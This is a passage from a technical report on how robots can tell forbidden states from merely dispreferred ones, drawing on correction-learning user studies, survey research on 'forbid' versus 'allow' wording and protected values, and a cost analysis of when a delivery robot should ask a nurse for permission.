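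This certificate covers only the mistake of making the box too small, because the proof assumes that some weights outside the box explain all the corrections. It doesn't apply when the model lacks a feature that matters to the person, or when the person has no absolute limit. The practical check can also raise a false alarm if the true constraint is just inside the edge of the box.

### What people taught the robots

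Xie and colleagues recruited 15 people from Arizona State University for three tasks. In two computer games, participants used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a narrow gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. Each participant played each game ten times. An attempt failed if the participant gave up or made more than 25 corrections. In the third task, participants pushed a real robot arm by hand until it could pour water into a sink as it moved past. Each participant made five attempts, with up to 15 corrections per attempt.

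Jin and colleagues had earlier run a similar study with 17 volunteers and two games, in which a robot arm had to avoid an obstacle and a drone had to fly through a gate. The robot learned a cost function instead of a constraint.

| Study and task | What the robot learned | Success rate | Corrections per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, drone and gate | Constraint | 89.3% | 15.7 |
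| Xie and colleagues, arm and slot | Constraint | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, pouring water | Constraint | 84.0% | 6.9 |
| Jin and colleagues, arm and obstacle | Cost | 97.6% | 3.7 |
| Jin and colleagues, drone and gate | Cost | 94% | 3.3 |

The later drone had to learn 20 weights instead of 7 and reach varying targets six times in a row, so the table doesn't show that costs are easier to teach than constraints.

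In the later study, most failures came from wrong corrections. The method never restores discarded weights, so a single push in the wrong direction can permanently remove the true constraint. Averaging several corrections before each cut helps, and Xie and colleagues suggest loosening the inequality slightly or filtering out likely mistakes. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more cautious version for learning rewards from comparisons. It collects answers in batches and decides where to cut by a vote within each batch. It did much better than an existing method when many answers were wrong. A constraint learner could probably use the same approach.

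The drone also learned only part of the constraint. Its targets were all above the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge and received most of its corrections there. The learned limit matched the top edge but not the bottom one. A hospital robot that always passed the ward on the same side would have the same problem.

### The same push can teach a limit or a cost

In both studies, people used directional corrections to steer a drone through a gate it couldn't see. One drone learned a limit it would never cross, while the other learned penalties it would weigh against everything else. Both usually succeeded, so success doesn't show whether people meant their corrections as strict limits or as preferences.

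*OopsieRecover* (2026) interprets corrections as costs too. When a person steers a robot's mug away from a coffee machine after a collision, the method infers the general aim of keeping clear of the machine while moving the mug to its tray. It turns this aim into a cost that applies under certain conditions, and a weight λ controls the trade-off between that cost and progress on the task. This helps the robot apply the correction in other scenes, but it gives people no way to mark something as forbidden.

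Treating every correction as evidence of a limit can also go wrong. Suppose a nurse dislikes having the robot near the ward but has no absolute limit, and prefers it to pass at 1.5 metres on ordinary trips. With the model above, the robot passes half a metre outside whatever limit it has learned, so it settles on a limit of 1 metre and the nurse stops correcting it. The certificate doesn't detect the error, because 1 metre is well inside the range of possible answers. When the robot later carries urgent blood, it won't go closer than 1 metre, although the nurse would let it go straight through the ward.

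Similar errors can occur even if the ward is forbidden, because the robot assumes that the nurse is as cautious as its γ implies. Suppose that the true minimum distance is 0.5 metres but the nurse has a γ of 2 instead of 0.5. This nurse would push the robot away when it passes at 1.5 metres, and the robot would mistake the extra caution for a larger forbidden area, concluding that the minimum is at least 1 metre. Xie and colleagues found that changing γ from 0.01 to 10 made no difference to how many corrections their method needed, but their simulated corrections came from the same formula, so they didn't test this mismatch.

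### Do people care more about safety near the boundary?

The barrier in B implies that people give safety more weight as the robot approaches the limit. The weight is γ divided by the margin, so it doubles whenever the margin halves, and it has no maximum. A fixed penalty for entering the ward doesn't imply this increase. Under that penalty, if the robot steers perfectly, passing ten centimetres from the doors is as good as passing at two metres, so a nurse who objects only to entry has no reason to correct it. In principle, a robot could use this difference to test whether the ward is forbidden.

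The simplest version of the test would fail because robots don't steer perfectly. A nurse who puts a ten-minute penalty on entering the ward will also worry more when the robot is close, since it is more likely to swerve in. Someone for whom the ward is forbidden but who trusts the steering completely would let the robot go right up to the doors, which corresponds to γ close to zero in the formula. Greater concern near the boundary may therefore show only that people expect the robot to make mistakes. It could also mean that the trolley disturbs sleeping patients more as it gets closer.

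A better test is to make the delivery more urgent and see whether people stop correcting the robot. The table shows the distances within which three nurses would push the robot away. The first nurse has a barrier at the doors with γ = 0.5. The other two have penalties of 10 and 1,000 minutes, and both think a robot passing at x metres enters by accident with probability exp(−2x).

| Delay for each extra metre | Forbidden (barrier) | 10-minute penalty | 1,000-minute penalty |
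|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.50 m | 1.50 m | 3.80 m |
| 10 minutes | 0.05 m | 0.35 m | 2.65 m |
| 50 minutes | 0.01 m | never | 1.84 m |

The distances are a poor guide to which nurse treats the ward as forbidden. At every level of urgency, the nurse with the 1,000-minute penalty pushes the robot away sooner than the nurse for whom the ward is forbidden. The useful evidence is in the last row, where the nurse with the ten-minute penalty no longer pushes the robot away. This nurse's concern for safety peaks at 20 minutes per metre, at the doors, and the delivery is now more urgent than that. The nurse with the 1,000-minute penalty would stop only when the urgency reached 2,000 minutes per metre. As with refusals, continued corrections only set a lower bound on the penalty.

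A correction towards the ward is more informative. Steering the robot into the ward is like answering yes to a question, and smaller corrections towards it can reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose the robot has learned a limit of 1 metre on ordinary trips, and on urgent ones the nurse keeps pushing it closer. No single limit fits the corrections from both kinds of trip, so the set of remaining candidates shrinks to almost nothing in the middle of the box. The published check covers only the edges of the box and would miss this. A robot could take the shrinkage as a sign that it has mistaken a preference for a limit, although a few wrong corrections would have the same effect.

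Nobody appears to have measured whether people's corrections follow this pattern. Xie and colleagues describe the growing concern near the boundary as an intuition and build it into their model. Their user studies recorded success rates and the number of corrections, but didn't vary the urgency of the task to see how people balanced it against distance from the boundary. An experiment could easily test this by telling one group that an area is off limits and another that entering it costs a stated amount, then recording where each group corrects the robot as the delay grows. It would also have to vary how reliably the robot steers, to separate people's objections to entering the area from their fear of accidents.

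### Asking for a demonstration of one thing

People don't always correct the things they care about. Suppose some nurses pass one metre from the ward doors and others pass four metres away. They may not mind how close they get, or they may be too busy steering a heavy trolley to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, which tries to separate indifference from inattention by asking for new demonstrations that concentrate on one feature.

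They extend noisily rational choice so that people can be careful about some features and careless about others:

P(route) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here θᵢ is how much the person values feature i and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. Only the product of the two affects behaviour. If a feature doesn't seem to affect someone's routes, either number could be close to zero, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which.

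The method has four steps:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady.
2. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to the feature, and works out which set of features people most probably neglected. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task.
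3. It names the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations, for example with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".
4. It learns a reward from all the demonstrations together. For a neglected feature it relies mainly on the new ones, and for the other features it relies mainly on the old ones.

In simulations of an arm carrying a cup of coffee, the robot learned the reward faster this way than by asking about random features. It did almost as well as a version that knew which features the demonstrator had neglected.

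The method wouldn't ask about a ward that staff never enter. The number of entries is always zero, and the method treats a feature that never varies as one that people attend to carefully. The robot would therefore treat the demonstrations as sufficient, although they don't show whether the ward is forbidden or dispreferred. Even a perfect answer would produce only a finite penalty, because the reward is a weighted sum.

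Merker and colleagues tested the request on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, first showed the motion it had learned, or named the feature it was uncertain about, either the distance to a person or the distance to a laptop. The researchers then added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a reward and measured how much the robot's choices improved, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test motions.

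When the robot's explanation named the feature, the score rose by 0.021. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot had shown its motion. Both differences from the explanation condition were statistically significant, but the robot had used the special weighting from step 4 only in that condition. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as those in the other two conditions.

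Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what people were focusing on, and there is little evidence that they gave better demonstrations. Knowing their focus can still be useful, because the robot has good reason to use the weighting only when it has told people what to focus on. After watching the robot's motion, participants often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn.

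The study couldn't test whether the method separates indifference from inattention. The researchers told all participants in advance that the robot should keep away from people and electronics, keep the mug upright and stay close to the table, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent. The explanation also always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test how well the robot can detect neglect in real people. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether a feature matters before asking for demonstrations.

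Participants also disagreed about what the request meant. When the robot named the distance to the person, the spread in that distance was more than three times as large as in the other conditions. The appendix to *Robots That Know What to Ask* explains that some thought they should show a safe working distance and others thought they should stay as far away as possible. The average distance hardly changed because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

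A safe working distance is a threshold beyond which extra distance has no value, whereas under a preference for staying as far away as possible, more distance is always better. A robot could tell the two apart by asking for a second demonstration in which every extra metre causes a delay, as long as it makes clear that it wants to learn the threshold. To learn whether the threshold is absolute, the robot would again have to test it with more at stake.

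## What goes wrong when people are asked directly whether something is forbidden?

The robot could instead ask a nurse whether the ward is forbidden. Survey researchers, marketing researchers and psychologists have asked people similar questions for decades. They found that when people answer wrongly, it is often by calling something forbidden that they would accept if enough were at stake. Some questions also change the attitude they are meant to measure.

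The earlier calculations mostly treated a wrong yes as no more likely than a wrong no. A direct question needs a separate probability for each. Let a be the probability that someone for whom entering the ward is forbidden answers "forbidden", and b the probability that someone who only dislikes entering it gives the same answer. The answer "forbidden" then multiplies the odds of a prohibition by a/b. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, it multiplies them by 19, and even odds become a probability of 95 per cent. If b is really 0.5, it multiplies them by only 1.9, and the probability should be 66 per cent.

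### Is "not allowed" the same as "forbidden"?

In 1941, the survey researcher D. Rugg reported asking some Americans whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. According to Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) in *Investigating variation in replicability*, 62 per cent said it should not allow them, but only 46 per cent said it should forbid them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* gives the figures as 75 and 54 per cent. The two sets of figures agree if the second leaves out people with no opinion, who would have been about one in six respondents.

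Rugg thought that the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) offers a more general explanation, based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults. Indifferent people don't want to forbid something or endorse it, so they answer "no" whether they are asked about forbidding it or allowing it. *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (Holleman, 2006) reports ten further experiments and finds that the extreme sound of "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" only partly explains these answers. The answers to "allow" questions also have a vaguer meaning, so people with the same attitude use them less consistently.

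Suppose the robot assigns a 20 per cent probability that the ward is forbidden, 50 per cent that it is dispreferred and 30 per cent that nobody minds. Suppose also that, of the people who only dislike the robot entering, 60 per cent would say no when asked whether it should be allowed in, and 20 per cent would say yes when asked whether it should be forbidden to enter. Everyone else answers both questions accurately. The table shows what the robot should believe after each answer.

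| Answer | Forbidden | Dispreferred | Nobody minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, forbid it" | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| "No, don't allow it" | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| "No, don't forbid it" | 0% | 57% | 43% |
| "Yes, allow it" | 0% | 40% | 60% |

A robot that treats "don't allow it" as a prohibition will usually be wrong. It can also make the opposite mistake of taking "don't forbid it" to mean that nobody minds, in which case it will wake the patients to save a minute.

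The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people, and reported a significant effect in 97 per cent of the samples. They put its size at 1.96 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 in the original, which seems too large. With yes-or-no answers from two equal groups, an effect of 1.96 requires a gap of at least 65 percentage points between the groups, and Rugg's gap was 16 or 21. This may be because the analysis compared the "yes" answers to the two questions with each other. Those would differ greatly even if the wording had no effect, since most people who say yes to one question should say no to the other.

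Wording effects also vary between countries. In 1974, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether an opponent of religion should be allowed "to speak" in their community, and 65.8 per cent agreed. When the question said "the freedom to speak", 71.7 per cent did. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) repeated this with 23,370 people in eleven countries. Adding "freedom" made a difference in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six, which they attribute to how much people in each country value freedom. A phrase like "patient safety" might have a similar effect on nurses, and the size of the effect in one hospital may not reliably predict its size in another.

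### "Totally unacceptable" features that people accept

Marketing researchers ask survey respondents a question close to the definition of a forbidden state. *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (Green and Srinivasan, 1990) describes a version in which respondents say whether any feature is so unattractive that they would reject every option with it, however good the option was otherwise. Researchers can then drop those features before asking about trade-offs.

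Klein (1986) and Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988) found that a significant fraction of people did not reject every option with a feature they had called "unacceptable". These people treated the feature as very undesirable and let other advantages make up for it. In this report's terms, they had called a dispreferred state forbidden.

Other studies found the opposite. Srinivasan asked 54 business students which features of a job were totally unacceptable, and several months later none had taken a job with a feature they had called unacceptable. In a study of coffee, brands that people had called totally unacceptable made up less than 1 per cent of the volume.

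These results are less contradictory than they seem. Finding no exceptions among 54 people is compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 5 per cent. More importantly, a real job offer tests a ban only if it has the unacceptable feature and is excellent in every other way, and few students can have received such an offer. Most students probably had acceptable alternatives, like staff who can avoid the ward with a two-minute detour.

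Predicting ordinary choices doesn't show whether a feature is forbidden or only dispreferred either. In both studies where people broke their own bans, assuming they would always reject the banned feature predicted about as many first choices as giving it the lowest possible value. Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992), in *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, gave each unacceptable feature a low but finite value. This predicted better than eliminating the options that had the feature, but no better than an ordinary trade-off model. Labelling a feature unacceptable therefore adds little to a company's sales forecast. But a robot needs to predict whether the ban still holds in the rare case where the alternative is terrible, and such cases hardly affect a forecast's average accuracy.

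Direct questions can also distort the estimated size of a penalty. Green and Srinivasan cite a study in which business students ranked salary only sixth among the features of a job when asked outright, but their choices between jobs implied that it mattered most. Nurses may likewise be reluctant to say how much they care about speed. Suppose a nurse gives the ward 60 points for importance and a ten-minute delay 10 points. The robot infers a penalty equal to 60 minutes of delay. If delays actually matter three times as much to her as she admits, the true penalty is 20 minutes.

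### Rules that give way to examples

In *Protected Values*, the psychologists Baron and Spranca (1997) use the term "protected values" for values that resist trade-offs with others, especially economic ones. They propose that these values come from rules about what a person may do rather than from concern about the results. Someone with a protected value for old forests would say that no benefit could justify clearing one.

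Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people mean it when they say an action is never acceptable. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students 13 situations, including dumping a factory's rubbish in a river and using lead pipes in a new water system. The students said whether each action was never acceptable, however great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They chose "never" 57 per cent of the time. For each "never" answer, the interviewer then asked them to try to think of benefits that would make the action acceptable.

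The students could think of an exception for 53 per cent of their "never" answers. They tended to find fewer exceptions to the rules that most of them had called absolute. Of the 88 per cent who ruled out lead pipes, 39 per cent could think of an exception, compared with 79 per cent of the much smaller group who refused to eat tuna when the fishing killed dolphins. But students who thought of an exception usually kept their answer. On average, they changed only about 10 per cent of their "never" answers, even though the interviewer had suggested that some of these might not be real protected values.

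These figures give a rough estimate of b, but it depends on what counts as a mistake. If a rule with an exception isn't absolute, then about 27 per cent of all the answers described absolute rules, and 30 per cent were overstatements. The students had therefore said "never" in 30 of the 73 per cent of cases where the rule was not absolute, which makes b about 0.4. If only the answers that students changed were mistakes, b is about 0.12. (Both estimates assume that nobody with an absolute rule failed to say so.)

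Either value undermines the method of raising the stakes, which worked well when people answered accurately. Suppose that a fraction b of the people who merely dislike the ward say "never" whatever detour the robot describes. Then

odds of "forbidden" after a refusal = odds before / [Q(d) + (1 − Q(d)) · b]

where Q(d) is again the probability that the penalty exceeds d if the ward is dispreferred. The table starts from even odds and uses the exponential prior from earlier, with a mean of ten minutes.

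| Detour refused | No overstated bans | b = 0.12 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 3.3 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 40 minutes | 55 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 100 minutes | 22,000 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

The odds that the ward is forbidden can never rise above 1/b, however long the detour. A robot that ignored the possibility of overstated bans would be almost certain that the ward was forbidden after one refusal with a 100-minute detour, but it should still assign a probability between 1/9 and 2/7 to the ward being only dispreferred.

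The second experiment gave fifty people recruited online a similar list of situations but more ways to answer, such as "acceptable if it saves a human life". They chose that option in 30 per cent of cases and economic benefits in 11 per cent. In 38 per cent, they said that they could not imagine any acceptable situation. The people and some of the situations were different, so the fall from 57 to 38 per cent is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that many people who say "never" haven't considered what benefits the act might bring. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* also suggests that some protected values are moral rules that people exaggerate through lack of imagination.

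An older survey shows a similar gap between general rules and particular cases. In 1983, McClosky and Brill reported that 89 per cent of Americans supported free speech for everyone, whatever their views, but only 29 per cent would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. Baron and Leshner point out that these answers may not conflict, since a right to speak does not have to include a right to speak on television. Their experiment avoided this problem by having people supply the exceptions themselves.

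Later experiments in the same paper varied the amount of harm and its probability. People claim the amount of harm makes no difference when a protected value is at stake, but they were less likely to call a violation unacceptable when it was small or improbable. Someone who says the robot must never enter the ward may therefore be thinking of it rolling past the beds, not of a one-in-10,000 chance that it drifts over the threshold. If the robot applies the ban to every such chance, it may refuse to use the corridor outside.

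### Questions that change the answer

Sometimes the question itself is the problem. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members must not compare it with ordinary goods. Making such a comparison, for example by setting a price on a vote, a baby or a human organ, is called a taboo trade-off. In two experiments, people responded to these trade-offs with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", which means acting to reaffirm the threatened value.

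Suppose the robot asks how many minutes the patients' safety is worth. A nurse may refuse to answer because the ward is forbidden, or because she thinks decent people don't trade patients' safety for time. If 90 per cent of nurses with an absolute rule would refuse, and so would 60 per cent of those without one, a refusal multiplies the odds that a nurse has such a rule by only 1.5. A robot that treats every refusal as a prohibition will therefore infer prohibitions that don't exist.

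The theory also predicts that people feel tainted by merely considering a taboo trade-off, and more so the longer they consider it. If so, asking about one can also distort their answers to later questions. A nurse who has just had to think about the price of a patient may reaffirm her principles by answering more strictly about the kitchen and the linen store. If this raises b from 0.3 to 0.6 and the robot still uses 0.3, it will give each "forbidden" twice as much weight as it should.

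Tetlock and colleagues predict that observers will be angrier with someone who thinks for a long time before defending a sacred value than with someone who defends it at once. A nurse answering in front of colleagues therefore has a reason to say "never" quickly. The robot shouldn't take a fast answer as a sign of a firmer rule, even though quick, confident answers suggest a large difference in value in most of the models described earlier.

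Less provocative questions can also affect answers to later ones. Silber and colleagues describe a 1948 survey in which 37 per cent of Americans said their country should admit communist reporters. The figure was 73 per cent among people who had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. The first question seems to have made people want to treat both sides alike. Klein and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind, significant in 36 per cent of their samples but clear in the combined data. If the robot asks whether porters may use the ward before asking whether it may do so itself, the nurse may give the same answer to both questions to be fair.

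A number in a question can also influence the answer. Klein and colleagues asked people to estimate quantities such as the population of Chicago after giving them a figure that was clearly too high or too low. Estimates moved towards the figure for all four quantities in every sample. These were estimates of facts, so the effect on preferences could differ. But if it carries over, a robot that first mentions a 100-minute detour and then asks for the longest one the nurse would accept will overestimate her penalty. Starting at five minutes would lead it to underestimate the penalty.

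The same choice can also be described as gaining forty minutes or losing them. Baron and Leshner cite earlier research in which some people would not destroy a forest for economic gain but would do so to prevent an economic loss. People may therefore refuse more often when told "going through the ward gets the blood there forty minutes sooner" than when told "going round makes the blood forty minutes late".

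Asking about "forbidding" something rather than "allowing" it can change people's attitudes as well as their answer to that question. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which a total of 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified crops, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. People's attitudes moved further from their original position when they were asked about forbidding the thing than when they were asked about allowing it. In one of the experiments, people asked about forbidding also judged the arguments for and against their own view more evenly.

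This matters if the robot explains why it is asking. If it says that the lift is broken and a patient is waiting, it is giving an argument for going through. After a question about forbidding, that argument may persuade a nurse who firmly objected at first, and the robot would then record a weaker rule than the one she held that morning. Her new answer may be more considered, but the robot should not treat the two answers as independent measurements of the same attitude.

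Asking can also change how people behave. A nurse who has told the robot "never" may avoid the ward afterwards to stay consistent with her answer, and the robot would then learn little more from watching her take detours. Asking how many minutes saved would justify entering the ward risks the opposite effect, because it can suggest that staff may break the rule whenever doing so saves enough time.

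### What makes the answers more reliable?

One remedy is to ask about both forbidding and allowing. In the example with three possibilities, everyone who says "no" to both questions merely dislikes the ward, so two "no" answers identify a dispreferred state with certainty. Real answers would be less conclusive, since Hippler and Schwarz found that indifferent people also say "no" to both. People may also try to be consistent if the questions come close together, so a gap of a few days would be better. If there is time for only one question, Holleman's results suggest using "forbid", because its answers have clearer meanings.

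Interviewers can also follow up every claimed ban. Green and Srinivasan describe a telephone survey in which people who answer "totally unacceptable" are immediately asked whether they would never buy such a product, even if it were the best on everything else. Green and Srinivasan advise telling people the full range of possibilities beforehand. Before asking whether the ward is off limits, the robot could explain that detours in this hospital run from two minutes to an hour, and that some deliveries are for patients in theatre. Sawtooth Software goes further and, as described earlier, offers people only bans that fit their previous choices.

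Asking for exceptions is riskier. It would have corrected many overstated bans in Baron and Leshner's interviews, but it might also pressure someone into giving up a real one. If the robot persuades one in ten nurses who hold an absolute rule to name an exception, and half of those who don't, a named exception is only 5 to 1 evidence for "dispreferred". That isn't enough to justify going in if the patients have no immune defences. A neutral list of circumstances that includes "none of these" would put less pressure on people than an invitation to change their answer.

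Choices with real consequences avoid some of these problems. Marketing researchers call this incentive alignment, and they usually arrange for people to receive one of the products they choose. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, note that incentive alignment and surveys that adapt to earlier answers have both improved forecasts of what people buy. The robot could tell a nurse that it will follow her answer on the delivery it is about to make. She would then have to live with a long detour if she refused, or a trolley among the patients if she agreed. But real deliveries rarely involve a detour of 100 minutes, so the robot would have to wait for the answers it most needs.

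The robot can also leave out the label and ask people to choose between whole trips. Conjoint analysis works this way, and this kind of question revealed how much the business students cared about salary. These questions avoid words like "unacceptable" that invite overstatement, but the method still records a prohibition as a large penalty, like the reward models described earlier.

The options in a question should be of the same kind where possible. Baron and Leshner found that people settled conflicts between two protected values in much the same way as conflicts between ordinary ones. A nurse who won't weigh patients against minutes may be willing to weigh the patients on the ward against the one in theatre. That comparison is also a more accurate description of an urgent delivery. People tended to feel that such conflicts don't happen in reality, so the robot would need to describe one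 that plainly could.

Making questions easier is an older idea in robotics. *Asking Easy Questions* observes that a robot unsure how fast to move might ask people to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. That question splits the robot's uncertainty neatly but is almost impossible to answer. The paper compares two rules for choosing questions, volume removal and information gain. Volume removal gives its highest score to a pair of identical options. People in the user study rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier. In simulations, adding the answer "about equal" reduced mistakes.

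Under the paper's model, with its setting for how large a difference people can notice, someone whose penalty for entering the ward exactly matches the detour gives the extra answer, "about equal", 46 per cent of the time. Someone for whom the ward is forbidden never gives it, since no finite detour is about as bad as entering. The answer therefore shows that the ward is dispreferred, as a yes would, and also gives the approximate size of the penalty.

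Otherwise, easy questions do little to correct overstated bans. A nurse who says "never" out of habit also finds a question about 100 minutes easy, so she answers confidently, and the model treats her confident answer as accurate. The paper acknowledges that the method is limited by the quality of its model of the person, and leaves adapting the model to each user for future work.

### Estimating how often each person overstates

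The robot could estimate b separately for each nurse. It would ask her about places it has seen her go through, mixed in with places it is unsure about. If she has taken a trolley through a place on a busy afternoon and later calls it forbidden, she is probably overstating.

Suppose one nurse does this for three out of ten such places and another for none. If the robot began by treating every value of b as equally likely, it now estimates b as (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.33, for the first nurse and 1/12, or 0.08, for the second. Each nurse then says that the ward is forbidden. Assuming that anyone with a real prohibition would say so, this multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 3 for the first nurse and by 12 for the second. Starting from even odds, the probability of a prohibition rises to 75 per cent for the first nurse and 92 per cent for the second.

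A robot that used the average of the two rates for everyone would trust the first nurse too much and the second too little. But ten places is a small sample, and someone who exaggerates about linen stores may be precise about patients. The nurse may also have thought the place was forbidden when she went through it, and regretted it afterwards.

### Why ask directly at all?

Direct questions take very little time. Green and Srinivasan report that asking people to rate features and their importance, which takes a single telephone interview, predicts choices roughly as well as conjoint analysis. They recommend it, alone or combined with other methods, when there are ten or more features. A hospital has far more than ten places that a robot might have to avoid, too many for anyone to work through forty imaginary trips for each.

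The answers can also come with reasons. If a nurse says "never, because those patients can't fight off an infection", the robot can infer what to do when the patients move to another floor, and when the ward is empty for cleaning. It couldn't infer that from a series of refusals at 12, 40 and 100 minutes. A reason also helps to expose an overstated ban. For example, "never, they're asleep" suggests that the rule may not apply at noon.

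It is also not obvious that conduct should overrule what people say. Baron and Leshner assume that people break their own protected values, but argue that those values are still relevant to policy. People may want public decisions to follow the values they hold on reflection, and someone who discovers that they have broken a rule may regret the act rather than give up the rule. On this view, a nurse who once cut through the ward at the end of a double shift did so because she was tired, and the robot would be wrong to conclude that she would break the rule for a large enough benefit.

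The argument is strongest for values that survive reflection, and the students gave exceptions to many of their rules as soon as someone asked for them. But even people who recognise exceptions may sensibly want a rule without any. Baron and Leshner mention an old utilitarian argument that when real exceptions are rare and hard to recognise, people do better by always following the rule than by judging each case.

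A nurse might carry urgent blood through a ward herself, because she can see which patients are at risk and wash her hands on the way, but still not want a robot to decide when a delivery is urgent enough. The ward is then forbidden to the robot, though not to her. Her own trips through the ward would mislead the robot, and so would her answer to "Would you go through?", so the robot has to ask "May I go through?" instead.

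## When is a question worth asking, and what should the agent do until it knows?

Even a short question such as "May I go through?" interrupts a nurse, so the robot should ask only if it expects the benefit of the answer to outweigh the interruption. If it doesn't ask, it has to choose between the ward and the detour without knowing whether the ward is forbidden.

### When to enter, ask or avoid

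Suppose the lift is out and the detour takes d = 40 minutes. The robot knows that if the ward is only dispreferred, entering it carries a penalty of w = 10 minutes. The penalty for interrupting a nurse is k = 2 minutes. Assume for now that the nurse always answers correctly.

The robot also needs a penalty F for entering a forbidden ward. Strictly, F should be infinite, because staff would not accept such an entry for any gain. But then the robot could never enter a ward while there was any doubt about whether it was forbidden, and there nearly always is some. Someone at the hospital has to decide how small a risk is acceptable, and can express that decision as a finite penalty, such as F = 10,000 minutes.

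If p is the probability that the ward is forbidden, the expected costs in minutes are

enter: pF + (1 − p)w

avoid: d

ask: k + pd + (1 − p)w

The last line assumes that w is smaller than d, so the robot goes through if the nurse says yes and takes the detour if she says no. Comparing the three costs gives two thresholds:

enter without asking if p < k / (F − d)

avoid without asking if p > 1 − k / (d − w)

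Here the robot should enter if p is below 0.02 per cent (about 1 in 5,000), take the detour if p is above 93 per cent, and ask if p is in between. The table shows how these thresholds change with the detour and the penalty for asking.

| Detour | Cost of asking | Enter if p is below | Avoid if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | never enter | always avoid |
| 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.02% | 60% |
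| 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.02% | 93% |
| 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.2% | 33% |
| 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In the last row, asking loses more than it could save, so a single threshold of (d − w) / (F − w) separates entering from avoiding. In the third row, asking is best for almost any p, because it takes two minutes, which is little compared with a needless detour, which wastes 30 minutes, or an entry into a forbidden ward.

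The upper threshold doesn't depend on F, so as long as answers are reliable, staff who disagree about how bad it would be to enter a forbidden ward can still agree on when the robot should stop asking and take the detour.

These figures are for a single delivery. If the detour takes 12 minutes, a yes saves only two minutes, which is as long as the question takes. But if the robot expects to face that detour thirty times and one answer covers every trip, a yes saves an hour, and asking is worthwhile unless p is above 97 per cent.

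### When no answer would change the route

On an ordinary day the detour takes four minutes. The robot should take it whether the ward is forbidden or carries a ten-minute penalty, so it has no reason to ask, however uncertain it is. A route's expected loss is the average of its expected losses after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. If the same route is best after every answer, asking leaves this average unchanged and interrupts someone.

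Unreliable permission can make a question worthless too. Suppose that when the ward is forbidden, one nurse in a hundred says yes by mistake. If the robot starts at p = 50 per cent, a yes lowers p to about 1 per cent. Entering is better than a 40-minute detour only when p is below 0.3 per cent, so the robot would take the detour whatever the nurse said. The same is true for any starting p above about 23 per cent. If a second nurse also said yes, and her mistakes were independent of the first nurse's, p would fall to about 0.01 per cent and the robot could go in.

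Overstated bans do much less harm here than mistaken permissions. If 40 per cent of the nurses who merely dislike the ward call it forbidden, the upper threshold falls only from 93 to 89 per cent. An overstated ban wastes 30 minutes, but a mistaken permission may put a trolley among patients without immune defences. A robot choosing between two ways of asking should therefore prefer the one that produces fewer mistaken permissions, even if it produces more overstated bans.

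The 2018 planner by Zhang and colleagues skips questions that can't change the plan. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest path crosses a carpet, and the other routes require opening a door and either moving one of two boxes or walking around them. The robot may need to ask about the carpet, the door or those two boxes, but never about a third box or another door. If the door has to stay shut, asking about the boxes is also pointless. When simulated users were very unlikely to allow any given change, questions rarely helped, however the robot chose them.

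### Staying out until someone gives permission

The robot in that work treats every unknown feature as locked until it has an answer. The planner chooses x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s, and sets it to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed. The robot's safety therefore doesn't depend on how well it chooses its questions. If it chooses them with a crude heuristic, it may miss a better route, but it will not enter a ward without permission.

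The robot may have no permitted route. Standing still is then the safest policy, but it is useless, so the 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues also requires the robot to reach its goal. A hospital would probably want to use that method before the 2018 one, so that the robot first finds any permitted way to deliver the blood and only then asks about shortcuts.

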